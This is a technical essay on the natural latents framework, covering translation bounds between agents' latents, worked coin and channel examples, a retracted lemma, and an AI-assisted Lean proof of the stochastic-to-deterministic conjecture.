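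The necessity half of Theorem 2 also holds approximately. If Alice wants every exact mediator to determine her latent to within ε bits, neither of her redundancy errors can exceed ε, because Bob could use X1 or X2 as his latent, and both are exact mediators. Conversely, if each redundancy error is at most ε, every exact mediator determines her latent to within 2ε bits. The necessary and sufficient bounds on her redundancy errors therefore differ by at most a factor of two.

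### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out one case numerically. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, X1 and X2. Before the flips, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bias is the mediator, and the redund is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median, so the redundancy error for that batch is also zero. The second batch usually, but not always, has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all possible pairs of head counts and find that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

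They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of a bias in that range is about 0.06. The uncertainty about the median is roughly 1 bit inside the range and almost zero outside it, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The paper's stated bound is about 0.12 bits because it uses a single figure for both redundancy errors and so counts 0.058 twice. Keeping the two errors separate gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, a calculation the paper leaves as an exercise. This bound is still slightly loose, since a direct calculation puts the uncertainty about the median, for someone who knows the bias, at about 0.041 bits. The remaining gap comes from step 2 and its counterpart for X2, where the derivation drops any information the mediator adds to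 an observable.

The median is a good redund but a poor natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since each gives a fairly good estimate of the bias, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. Its mediation error is about 2.9 bits, but this error doesn't affect the bound.

### What a small entropy buys

Saying that Bob's latent determines Alice's "to within 0.058 bits" doesn't tell anyone how often a translation would go wrong. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open, in a footnote, whether a low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. An older result settles this. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, recount that Rényi proved in 1966 that the best guess of one variable from another is wrong with probability at most the conditional entropy in bits.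 In 1970 Hellman and Raviv halved this:

P(best guess is wrong) ≤ ½ H(Λ′|Λ).

The function maps each value of Λ to the most likely value of Λ′ given that value. For the coin, an entropy of 0.058 bits means that the best guess of the median from the bias is wrong at most 2.9 per cent of the time. The actual error rate is about 1.3 per cent.

The formula is useless for large entropies. If a thousand values are equally likely, it gives an upper bound of about 5 on the probability of error, but no probability can exceed 1. Santhi and Vardy give another bound, 1 − 2^(−H), which is always below 1 and gives the exact answer, 0.999, in this example. Their bound is somewhat weaker than the formula when there are only two possible values.

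### An average can hide a total failure

Conditional entropy is an average over the values of the mediator, weighted by the probabilities the agents give them. An average of 0.1 bits could mean slight uncertainty at every value, or it could mean that Bob's latent determines Alice's nine times in ten and leaves two equally likely values the tenth time. In the second case, the error rate is 5 per cent, which is exactly Hellman and Raviv's bound.

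The coin example is closer to the second kind. If the bias is 0.6, the chance that a thousand flips give a majority of tails is less than one in a billion. If the bias is exactly one half, the medians of the two batches differ about half the time. The average is low because nearly fair coins are rare under the uniform prior. Most coins in circulation are nearly fair, so if two agents kept that prior and tested ordinary coins, the translation would often fail even though the theorem is correct.

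A low average limits how often the uncertainty can be large. If the average is 0.058 bits, cases with at least half a bit of uncertainty have a total probability of at most 0.058/0.5, or about 12 per cent. This limit is little help if those are the cases that matter.

The problem is even worse for rare events, because they contribute so few bits. Suppose a building has a fire one day in a thousand, and its two smoke detectors sound exactly when there is a fire. Alice's latent is whether there is a fire, and its redundancy errors are zero. Bob gives the detectors the right joint probabilities, but his latent is empty. His mediation error is only 0.011 bits, because the detectors share only that much information, so the theorem guarantees that his latent determines Alice's to within 0.011 bits. The guarantee holds, but the best guess of Alice's latent from Bob's is always "no fire", which is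 right on 99.9 per cent of days and wrong on every day with a fire.

The error should be compared with the entropy of Alice's latent. An error of 0.011 bits would be tiny for a latent with 3 bits of entropy, but the fire latent has only 0.011 bits, so Bob has missed all of it. The theorem is stated only in absolute bits.

### Single rolls and blocks of rolls

Every redundancy error counts in the bound, so the amount of data in each observable matters a great deal. This is why Wentworth and Lorell split their thousand die rolls into two blocks. The arithmetic is easier with a coin, which is a two-sided die. With the uniform prior again, let the latent be whether the coin favours heads. This latent has 1 bit of entropy before any flips.

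A single flip gives little information about which side the coin favours. After a head, the probability that it favours heads is three quarters, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the two observables are single flips, the bound is therefore 1.62 bits even with an exact mediator, which is more than the latent's total entropy. A block of 500 flips leaves about 0.06 bits, so two blocks give a bound of about 0.12 bits.

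Single flips come close to satisfying the weaker form of redundancy, where one may leave out any single flip, because any 999 of them leave just 0.04 bits of uncertainty. But the proof counts this error separately for each observable, so in the bound for many observables the errors for 1,000 flips add up to about 40 bits, even though the flips contain no less information than the blocks do.

Grouping flips into blocks preserves mediation, because flips that are independent given the bias stay independent given the bias when grouped. The blocks don't have to include every flip. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* states the theorem for any two groups of observables that don't overlap, so Alice can pick the two that suit her latent best.

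The drawback of grouping, as with the regrouped digits, is that the latent doesn't have to explain the dependence inside a block. Suppose someone secretly changes the die after roll 500, and the two dice have unrelated biases. If the blocks are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, they have nothing in common, and a constant is the natural latent. If the blocks are instead the odd-numbered and even-numbered rolls, each contains 250 rolls of each die, so the blocks share information about both biases.

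Grouping the flips cannot help when there are only two in total, which is the standard example without a good natural latent. The errors of three candidate latents under the uniform prior, given below in bits, show what "good" has to mean here.

| Latent over two flips | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| The first flip | 0 | 0 and 0.92 |
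| Whether the coin favours heads | 0.01 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

The constant explains none of the 0.08 bits that the two flips share. Its error is small in absolute bits only because the flips share so little. The other two latents explain most or all of the shared information, but at least one flip does not reveal them.

### Rounding and the last few digits

So far the bias has served only as a mediator. The exact bias can't serve as Alice's latent, because it is a real number with infinitely many digits and no finite batch of flips can determine them all, so H(Λ|X1) is infinite. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* accordingly claims only that one can estimate a die's bias "to reasonable precision" from either batch of rolls. Alice therefore has to round the bias, but Bob can use it unrounded, since his latent only has to mediate in the proof and the exact bias does that perfectly.

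Rounding creates boundaries, and near a boundary the two batches can point to different sides of it. If Alice records the bias in steps of a tenth and the true value is 0.301, one batch may well suggest 0.29 and the other 0.31. The estimates are as close as anyone could wish, but they fall into different steps. Coarser steps mean fewer boundaries and less disagreement, but they also discard information that the batches share, so the mediation error goes up. For two batches of 1,000 flips and the uniform prior, the approximate errors in bits are these:

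| Latent over two batches | Redundancy error from each batch | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 3.9 |
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| The bias in steps of a tenth | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| The unrounded bias | infinite | 0 |
| The exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips | 6.1 | 5.1 |

So a rounded bias is a fairly rough natural latent at this sample size. The disagreement at any fixed boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips. With a million flips in each batch, the redundancy error for steps of a tenth drops to about 0.01 bits. But the batches then also agree on finer digits of the bias, and steps of a tenth leave more than 5 bits of that agreement unexplained, so Alice has to use smaller steps as the data grows.

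The data also don't determine where the boundaries should go. If Bob also uses steps of a tenth but shifts them by half a step, most of his steps straddle one of Alice's boundaries, and his latent leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about hers. This is within the bound of about 1.5 bits, most of which comes from Bob's mediation error. The problem doesn't arise when the possible values lie far apart, as with the coin that lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, because such values need no rounding.

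Looser definitions of redundancy avoid the infinite error by allowing noise in the latent. Even so, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that one run of rolls misses about half a bit of the unrounded bias, however long the runs are.

The last row of the table is a two-batch version of Wentworth and Lorell's warning about exact frequencies. The share of heads among all 2,000 flips fails both conditions, even though it is typically within about 0.01 of the bias. Mediation fails because, given the total number of heads, the number in the first batch determines the number in the second exactly. The resulting error of 5.1 bits is larger than the constant's, so this latent creates more dependence than it explains. Redundancy fails because neither batch is enough to determine how many heads the other contains.

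The problem comes entirely from the last few digits of the share of heads. Knowing whether the total is 1,012 or 1,013 tells us almost nothing about the coin, but it can let us work out a missing flip from the other flips. The last few digits of the bias contain no such information about individual flips. Rounding the share of heads to the nearest tenth removes this information and makes the share almost as good a latent as the rounded bias. Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point. Two numbers can agree to two decimal places and still differ completely as latents, because the theorem's errors are measured in bits of information, not numerical closeness.

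## Whether agents with noisy latents are covered

The translation theorem that Wentworth and Lorell published in September 2025 requires each observable to nearly determine Alice's latent. The theorem covers a noisy latent, such as the exact temperature of the bathroom with the foggy mirror, only if Alice can replace it with a coarser one. So it matters whether a good stochastic natural latent guarantees that a good deterministic one exists over the same observables.

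In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. They hoped the deterministic errors would be at most two or three times the stochastic ones, and they wanted a bound that holds for stochastic errors of any size and shrinks to zero with them. Such a bound exists, but their first proof of it was wrong, and the factor in the correct proof is so large that the bound usually guarantees nothing in practice.

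### Blocks in the exact case

The proof is short when the stochastic conditions hold exactly. Write the probabilities of the observables as a table, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. Link any two cells that have positive probability and share a row or a column. A block is a set of cells connected by such links. The running example has two blocks, one for each value of S.

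1. Exact redundancy means that P(λ | x1, x2) = P(λ | x1) = P(λ | x2). Linked cells therefore give the latent the same probabilities, and so do all the cells in a block. For someone who knows the block, the latent and the observables are independent.
2. Each row lies in a single block, and so does each column. The block's label is therefore a function of X1 alone and of X2 alone, which makes it a redund.
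3. The latent mediates, so by Theorem 1 it determines the label. By step 1 it reveals nothing else about the observables. Since X1 and X2 are independent given the latent, they must also be independent given the label.

The label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent. If Alice starts with (S, N), where N is the irrelevant coin flip, the label is S alone.

This argument fails once the conditions are only approximate. If the second copy of S is wrong one time in a hundred, every cell has positive probability and the whole table is one block. The block's label is then constant and leaves about 0.92 bits of dependence unexplained, even though the first digit of X1 is an excellent latent. A proof for the approximate case needs a way to ignore weak links that works for every possible table.

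Some loss is unavoidable. Take three fair bits, X1, X2 and Λ, which all match 85 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases one of them differs from the other two, and each is the odd one out 5 per cent of the time. The errors of several latents, in bits, are these:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ, judged as a stochastic latent | 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.27 |
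| Λ, judged as a deterministic latent | 0.09 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 1.03 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 and 0 | 0.53 |

No function of the two observables has a lower total than the copy, so the best deterministic latent has a total about 1.7 times that of the noisy one. Rounding doesn't help here, because Λ is already a single bit.

The three stochastic errors are equal because the stochastic conditions treat the three variables alike, requiring each to mediate between the other two. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, this makes stochastic natural latents fairly easy to look for in data, which is a practical reason to convert them.

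### The first proof and its flaw

That post announced a proof in August 2025, with a factor of 9. The proof first redraws the latent from its distribution given X2 alone. X1 then adds no information about the new latent once X2 is known, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. Next, the proof looks for a latent that keeps this error at zero and for which none of the other errors can be reduced without raising another. Any two values of such a latent that are compatible with the same value of X2 lead to the same predictions, so one can merge them without increasing any error, and X2 then determines the merged latent.

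To show that the redrawing does not weaken the other conditions too much, the proof relied on a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, the redrawn latent's remaining redundancy error is at most 9ε.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the lemma's proof had to switch to Hellinger distance, which does. The proof first replaced the latent with a blank most of the time. This scaled all the errors down by the same factor, so a bound on tiny errors would also give a bound on all errors. For tiny errors, the proof then replaced KL divergence with squared Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance is based on the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. In suitable units, three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, so the squared distance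 is at most 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026). The switch to Hellinger distance is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Hiding the latent makes both probabilities small but leaves their ratio unchanged, so it doesn't make the approximation more accurate. If one small probability is ten times the other, the KL divergence is about 1.5 times the approximation, and if it is a thousand times the other, the divergence is about 3.2 times the approximation.

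The lemma itself is false, and not just its proof. Suppose X1 and X2 are both 1 half of the time. Otherwise X1 is 0, and X2 is also 0 except one time in a million. The latent is a lamp that flashes with probability 1/100 when X1 is 1 and never flashes when X1 is 0. Given X1, X2 adds nothing about the lamp. Given X2, X1 adds only about 7 billionths of a bit. But if we redraw the lamp's state from X2 alone, it can flash when X1 is 0 and X2 is 1. Someone who knows only that X1 is 0 would expect a flash about once in a hundred million cases, and KL divergence charges heavily for such surprises. The new redundancy error is about 14 times the old one. If X2 is wrong one time in a trillion instead of one in a million, the ratio doubles, and it has no upper limit. (The one combination that never occurs here, where X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, can have a tiny positive probability without changing this.)

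Gillen and Harwood's own counterexamples were more complicated, and Lorell helped them strengthen these until the ratio was unbounded. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their tests but had attributed them to numerical error. They accepted the correction, marked the August proof as invalid, and at one point were more than 80 per cent sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

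They did prove a weaker replacement. If one redraws the latent from one observable and then from the other, the divergence of the original distribution from the final one is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. This wasn't enough to repair the proof. The divergence is an average over the original distribution, where the lamp never flashes while X1 is 0, so it doesn't limit the error of the redrawn latent.

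The translation theorem remained valid because its proof assumes a deterministic latent and never uses the lemma. But for about a year, nobody had a valid proof that the theorem covers agents with noisy latents.

### Searching for a counterexample

Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, pointed out that every pair of observables has some easy deterministic latents. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), and a copy of one observable has a total error equal to the uncertainty it leaves given the other. So a deterministic latent always exists whose total error is at most

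min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

The conjecture would follow if every noisy latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A reader commenting on Gillen and Harwood's post showed that such a bound can't hold in general, using what is essentially a longer version of our running example. If two strings share their first half and have independent second halves, all three quantities are large, yet the shared half is an exact natural latent.

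The numerical evidence was better. For two fair bits, Gillen and Harwood came close to a full proof, and the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. They also ran automated searches for tens of hours over observables with three values each, and found ratios of about 1.79, apart from a few larger ones that they traced to optimiser failures. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but it couldn't rule out that the ratio grows with larger observables, where their optimiser got stuck increasingly often.

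### The machine-checked proof

Lorell settled the matter in August 2026 with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. He had spent about a month getting AI models to write it. The theorem concerns observables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ over X1 and X2, there is a function Γ of the observables such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)],

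with C = 1771. The same constant works however many values the observables have, so finer measurements don't weaken the bound.

The new constant isn't directly comparable with the old factor of 9, which applied to each error separately. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the new theorem only guarantees that each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε.

We can combine this with the translation bound. If Alice's noisy latent ΛA has a total stochastic error of s, and Bob's latent is ΛB, then

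H(Γ|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + C · s.

So Bob's latent approximately determines Γ if C · s is small. But Γ is a replacement for Alice's latent, and Bob's latent may not determine the original. In the bathroom example, Bob may be able to recover whether the room is warm enough for fog, but he isn't guaranteed to recover the temperature in Alice's model.

Other contributors have since lowered the constant with the help of AI models. One announced 698, and Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, reported that this proof passed Lean's checks in a clean copy of the files, although the main theorems in those files still had 1771. The constant claimed in a later submission to the same Lean project is 96. Lorell's tests had suggested that the true constant is about 1.838. One reader doubted this and offered to prove in Lean that it exceeds 1.9, and someone else then announced a lower bound of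 1.948. If both of the latest claims are correct, the best possible constant is between 1.948 and 96.

There is also a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. Its author credits it mainly to GPT-5.6. The proof covers the requirement that each observable alone determines the latent, the weaker requirement that all but one of them together determine it, and every requirement in between.

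### Why the size of the constant matters

Suppose Alice's noisy latent has a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits, which is very good. What the theorem then guarantees depends almost entirely on the constant:

| Constant | Status | Guaranteed total error of Γ, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Lean proof, August 2026 | 17.7 |
| 96 | Claimed in a later Lean submission | 0.96 |
| 2 | Roughly what the numerical searches suggest | 0.02 |

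If Bob's latent mediates exactly, an error of 0.02 bits means his best guess of Γ is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. With an error of 0.96 bits the limit is 48 per cent, and with 17.7 bits there is no useful limit.

Harwood's easy latents make the problem worse. A constant latent has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem guarantees nothing new unless C · s is smaller than that. With C = 1771 and s = 0.01 bits, the observables would have to share more than 17.7 bits. If they share 1 bit, as in the running example, s would have to be below about 0.0006 bits. With C = 2, any s below 0.5 bits would be small enough.

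The proven bound can be far above the actual error, as it is for two batches of a thousand flips of a coin of unknown bias. If Alice's latent is the bias recorded to many decimal places, each batch would add about half a bit of information about it to what the other gives, so the total stochastic error is about 1 bit. The theorem then bounds the deterministic error at 1,771 bits. Using a constant as the latent gives an error of only 3.9 bits, and using the bias recorded in steps of a tenth gives about 1.6. Alice therefore has a fairly good replacement for her latent, but she knows this from direct calculation and not from the theorem.

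### Holding the mediation error fixed

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so Γ can have a larger mediation error if its redundancy error is smaller. One contributor wanted a stronger version, in which Γ mediates at least as well as the noisy latent and has redundancy errors at most a constant times the noisy latent's. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample, and the contributor agreed that this version is false.

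The counterexample uses two fair bits, X1 and X2, that differ with some fixed probability below one half, say 1/10. Their mutual information is then 0.531 bits. The noisy latent equals X1 with probability 1/100 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99 per cent of 0.531, or 0.526 bits, but its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits.

A constant can't replace the noisy latent, because its mediation error of 0.531 bits is slightly too high. Any other function of the observables must assign different values to some of the table's four cells. The cells form a ring in which neighbours share a row or a column. Dividing the ring takes at least two cuts between neighbours, and each cut adds 0.234 bits of redundancy error. The total is at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the noisy latent's 0.0047. If the latent reveals X1 one time in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000.

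The noisy latent has an advantage because it can mix a copy of X1 with a constant by coin flip, whereas a function has to be one or the other. But the failure depends on the exact limit. If we allow 0.006 bits more mediation error, the constant qualifies, and it has no redundancy error. The bound on the sum also holds here, since the noisy latent's total error is 0.530 bits and the constant's is 0.531.

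### What the Lean check covers

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps of a proof, certifies that a formal statement follows from its definitions and a few standard axioms. This is useful after the failure of the first proof, because the kernel would not accept an approximation outside the range where it is valid. But it can't certify that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. For example, *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results and lists 19 of them as proving less than the results they are named after.

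This concern applies especially to AI-written proofs, because models sometimes add assumptions that make the proof easier. Before Lorell's proof appeared, another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand. He later connected the proof to his version with a small amount of extra code, and ran the result through a checker designed to catch invalid proofs that Lean's usual checker might accept. These checks make it unlikely that the original theorem, with its constant of 1771, proves something other than the conjecture.

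The check also doesn't make the proof understandable. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, and he still wants a simpler proof that constructs Γ. For finite observables, Alice could in principle try every way of grouping the cells of her table, but even a four-by-four table has more than ten billion groupings.

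## A counterexample for agents whose predictions nearly agree

Every bound so far assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe their theorems as "robust to approximation error in the natural latent conditions" (mediation and redundancy). They make no such claim about agreement on observables, because Wentworth had already published a counterexample in the June 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Ideally, if two agents' distributions were within ε bits of each other in KL divergence, their natural latents would hold the same information about the observables to within some fixed multiple of ε. Wentworth concluded, "Tiny mixtures rule out any claim along those lines." Readers of the 2025 paper who asked about near agreement were told that the theorems still did not cover it.

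The gap matters because two learners with different data or different abilities will hardly ever agree exactly.

### A channel that copies or scrambles

A channel takes in a uniformly random string of a million bits, X1, and outputs another million-bit string, X2. Under one hypothesis, the channel copies X1, so X2 is identical to X1 and the string is an exact natural latent with a million bits of entropy. Under the other, the channel scrambles X1, so X2 is a fresh random string independent of X1 and a constant is an exact natural latent.

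Alice is almost sure that the channel copies, and Bob is almost sure that it scrambles. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion:

Alice's distribution = (1 − 2^−50) · copying + 2^−50 · scrambling

Bob's distribution = 2^−50 · copying + (1 − 2^−50) · scrambling

Alice gives a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 to both strings being some particular x. Bob's probability is about 2^−50 times hers, and nearly all of it comes from the small probability he gives to copying. The logarithm of the ratio is 50, and Alice expects a matching pair almost every time, so D(Alice‖Bob) is about 50 bits. The same calculation for a pair of unrelated strings puts D(Bob‖Alice) at about 50 bits too. So 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn either agent's distribution into the other's.

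Alice uses X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X1 obviously determines it. X2 determines it unless the channel scrambles, in which case all million bits are missing, so the redundancy error from X2 is about 2^−50 × 1,000,000, or 9 × 10^−10 bits. Bob uses a constant, which is perfectly redundant. Its mediation error is the information the strings share in his model, which is again about a million bits times 2^−50. The errors, in bits, are these:

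| Latent | Error | In Alice's model | In Bob's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Mediation | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | Redundancy, from X1 and from X2 | 0 and 9 × 10^−10 | 0 and 1,000,000 |
| A constant | Mediation | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| A constant | Redundancy, from X1 and from X2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Each agent has a latent whose total error is below a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits about the strings and Bob's contains none. If Alice expected to lose at most a few times 50 bits in translation because the divergence is 50 bits, she would be wrong by a factor of thousands.

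The errors can be made arbitrarily small while the difference between the latents grows without limit. For a channel of N bits and a probability of 2^−M for the other hypothesis, the errors are about N/2^M, the divergence is about M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. (The post gives the general divergence as about 2^−M, which doesn't fit its own example.) If M is twice log2 N, the errors are about 1/N and the latents differ by 2^(M/2) bits, which grows exponentially with the divergence.

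### Whether these agents nearly agree

A divergence of fifty bits is very small compared with a million bits. Averaged over the two million bits that the agents observe, it is 0.000025 bits per observed bit, so by that measure Alice and Bob agree almost perfectly.

The two agents are, however, nearly as far apart as possible in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Alice assigns the event "the strings match" a probability of 1 − 2^−50, and Bob assigns it about 2^−50, so the total variation is about 1 − 2^−49. Anyone who saw the two strings could tell which agent had been right.

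Wentworth agrees that the two distributions are intuitively very different, and that a small KL divergence may be the wrong test of closeness. But he prefers to keep using KL divergence because it fits into information theory and the thermodynamic methods he hopes to use later.

Small differences add up, however, which is a reason not to dismiss the example as a trick of measurement. The divergence over a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Suppose two language models predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their predictions diverge by 0.01 bits per token, about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56 per cent of the time. Over 5,000 tokens, the divergence comes to 50 bits. The total variation also grows, and for 5,000 flips of those two coins it is above 0.999. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions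 at every token and still be as far apart over a long text as Alice and Bob are over the channel.

Their latents can still match. The coin flips are independent in both models, so a constant is an exact natural latent for both, however many flips there are. In the channel example, all 50 bits of divergence concern whether the channel copies, which determines how a million other bits depend on each other. If it does copy and Bob sees X2 one bit at a time, he predicts worse than Alice by about one bit on each of the first 50 matches. By then he has come to believe that the channel copies, and he predicts as well as she does from there on. An average over the whole sequence can't distinguish this case from the coins, so a low average gap between two models' predictions is poor evidence that they share latents.

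### Where the proof breaks

Theorem 1, that a mediator determines every redund, concerns a single distribution, and it remains true inside Bob's model. There it gives

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ 9 × 10^−10 + 0 + 1,000,000,

which is correct and useless. The damage happens one step earlier, when the proof carries the redundancy of Alice's latent from her model into Bob's. In the exact case this step is trivial, because both agents are certain that f1(X1) = f2(X2). Here the redundancy error from X2 is under a billionth of a bit in her model and a million bits in his.

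Wentworth and Lorell have a rule, *factorization transfer*, for carrying properties between nearby distributions. If a distribution R satisfies a condition like mediation exactly, and D(P‖R) is at most ε, then P satisfies the same condition with an error of at most ε. To prove this, they split D(P‖R) into one term for each variable and subtract nonnegative quantities, which leaves P's error. If Alice's latent were exactly natural, Bob could attach it to his own model, using her probabilities for it given the observables. Both conditions would then hold in his model with an error of at most D(Bob‖Alice).

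The rule requires R to satisfy the condition exactly. The paper doesn't connect this requirement to the channel, but we can check that it is where the argument fails. A constant mediates exactly if the channel only ever scrambles, so its mediation error in each agent's model is that agent's divergence from pure scrambling. The three relevant divergences are

D(Bob‖scrambling) ≈ 9 × 10^−10 bits,

D(Alice‖Bob) ≈ 50 bits,

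D(Alice‖scrambling) ≈ 1,000,000 bits.

If KL divergence obeyed the triangle inequality, the third divergence could be only slightly above 50 bits. It is much larger because only Bob's allowance for copying keeps Alice's distribution within 50 bits of his. Bob gives copying so little probability that removing the allowance barely changes his distribution, measured by his own probabilities. But without it, a matching pair has a surprisal of a million bits.

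The errors are bounded if the agents' predictions agree exactly and the latent is approximate, or if the latent is exact and the predictions are 50 bits apart. No bound of this kind holds when both the agreement and the latent are approximate.

### What close agreement on every event guarantees

Total variation distance works better. Wentworth and Lorell don't derive a guarantee from it, but we can get one from a standard entropy continuity argument. Let t be the total variation distance between the agents' distributions, and let Alice's latent be a function of X1 with K possible values.

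1. Two distributions with total variation t have a common part of weight 1 − t. Each is a mixture of this common part and a remainder of weight t.
2. In Bob's model, learning whether an observation came from the common part or the remainder supplies at most h(t) bits, where h(t) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t. In the remainder, the uncertainty about ΛA is at most log2 K.
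3. The common part contributes no more uncertainty to Bob's average than Alice's whole average, since her distribution contains the same part with the same weight.

Adding these up gives

H(ΛA|X2) in Bob's model ≤ H(ΛA|X2) in Alice's model + t · log2 K + h(t).

X1 determines ΛA in both models, so Theorem 1 in Bob's model now says

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X2) in Alice's model + t · log2 K + h(t).

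In the running example, suppose Alice is certain that the first digits match, while Bob thinks they differ one time in a hundred. The exact proof fails, and D(Bob‖Alice) is infinite. But the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.01 and the latent has two values, so the disagreement adds at most 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 bits. If Bob uses X2 as his latent, the actual loss is 0.08 bits.

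For the channel, t is almost 1 and log2 K is a million, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. If t were one in a million, Alice could lose only about 1 bit of her million-bit latent because of Bob's disagreement. If t were one in a thousand, she could lose about 1,000 bits, and a loss of that size can occur. Suppose Alice is certain that the channel copies, and Bob gives scrambling one chance in a thousand. He can then use a latent that contains the string when the channel copies and is blank otherwise. The loss averages 1,000 bits because the entire string is lost one time in a thousand.

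A small enough KL divergence also helps, because it limits total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, t is at most the square root of about 0.35 times the divergence in bits. If the divergence over the whole of X1 and X2 is 0.01 bits, t is at most 0.06, and the effect of the disagreement is at most about 6 per cent of the number of bits in a large latent. Above roughly 2.9 bits, the inequality no longer restricts t. If the divergence is 0.01 bits per token, a text passes that point after about 290 tokens.

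### Redrawing the observables

Wentworth's own remedies start with a different choice of latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, another post from June 2024, describes how to construct a natural latent without knowing in advance what it is. The agent redraws every observable once, at the same time, from its probabilities given the others. With two observables, the agent draws a new X1 given the old X2 and a new X2 given the old X1, and the redrawn pair is the latent. The post claims that this latent is "competitively optimal", meaning roughly that its errors are not far above those of the best latent available.

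Under Alice's model, the redrawn pair is almost always two copies of the string, while under Bob's it is almost always noise. The two latents therefore still differ by about a million bits in the information they carry about the strings. But the agents nearly agree on what any given value of the latent implies about the strings. Given the pair (x, x), Bob concludes, as Alice does, that both strings were x, because copying is far more likely than a coincidence. They disagree more when the pair consists of unrelated strings, since Alice still looks for a copied string in it and Bob infers nothing. Wentworth puts the expected difference at about 100 bits.

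An addition of 9 July 2024 to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* generalised this to any pair of distributions. It bounds the expected divergence between what the two agents infer about the observables from the same value of the redrawn latent. The observables contribute D(P‖Q) and each of the n redrawn variables contributes at most D(P‖Q), so the total is at most (n + 1) · D(P‖Q). For the channel, the bound is 150 bits, which is quite good.

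The bound gets worse as the number of variables, n, grows. If each of 5,000 tokens counts as an observable and the agents are 50 bits apart over the whole text, the bound is about 250,000 bits. Wentworth calls it mediocre and suggests using only a few variables at a time. He expects that a better proof could improve the factor of n a lot.

### A latent that is natural for both agents

For the channel, a simpler latent than the redrawn pair also works. Let the latent be the string itself if X1 and X2 match, and a blank if they don't. We can call it the matched string. Given its value, X1 and X2 are either fixed or practically independent, so it mediates. Someone who has seen only one of the strings lacks only the answer to whether the other one matches. The total errors of three latents, in bits, are these:

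| Latent | Alice's model | Copying and scrambling equally likely | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 9 × 10^−10 | 500,001 | 1,000,000 |
| A constant | 1,000,000 | 499,999 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| The matched string | 9 × 10^−14 | 2 | 9 × 10^−14 |

The matched string is a natural latent in both models, with errors about ten thousand times smaller than those of the latents in the counterexample. It contains a million bits in Alice's model and almost none in Bob's, but only because she expects a match and he doesn't.

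It is also translatable in a strong sense if Bob's latent mediates exactly. By Theorem 1, Bob's latent then leaves at most 9 × 10^−14 bits of uncertainty about the matched string. Matches have a probability of only 2^−50 in his model, and dividing by that probability gives an average uncertainty of at most about 103 bits out of a million when the strings match, so Bob's latent must contain nearly the whole string in that case.

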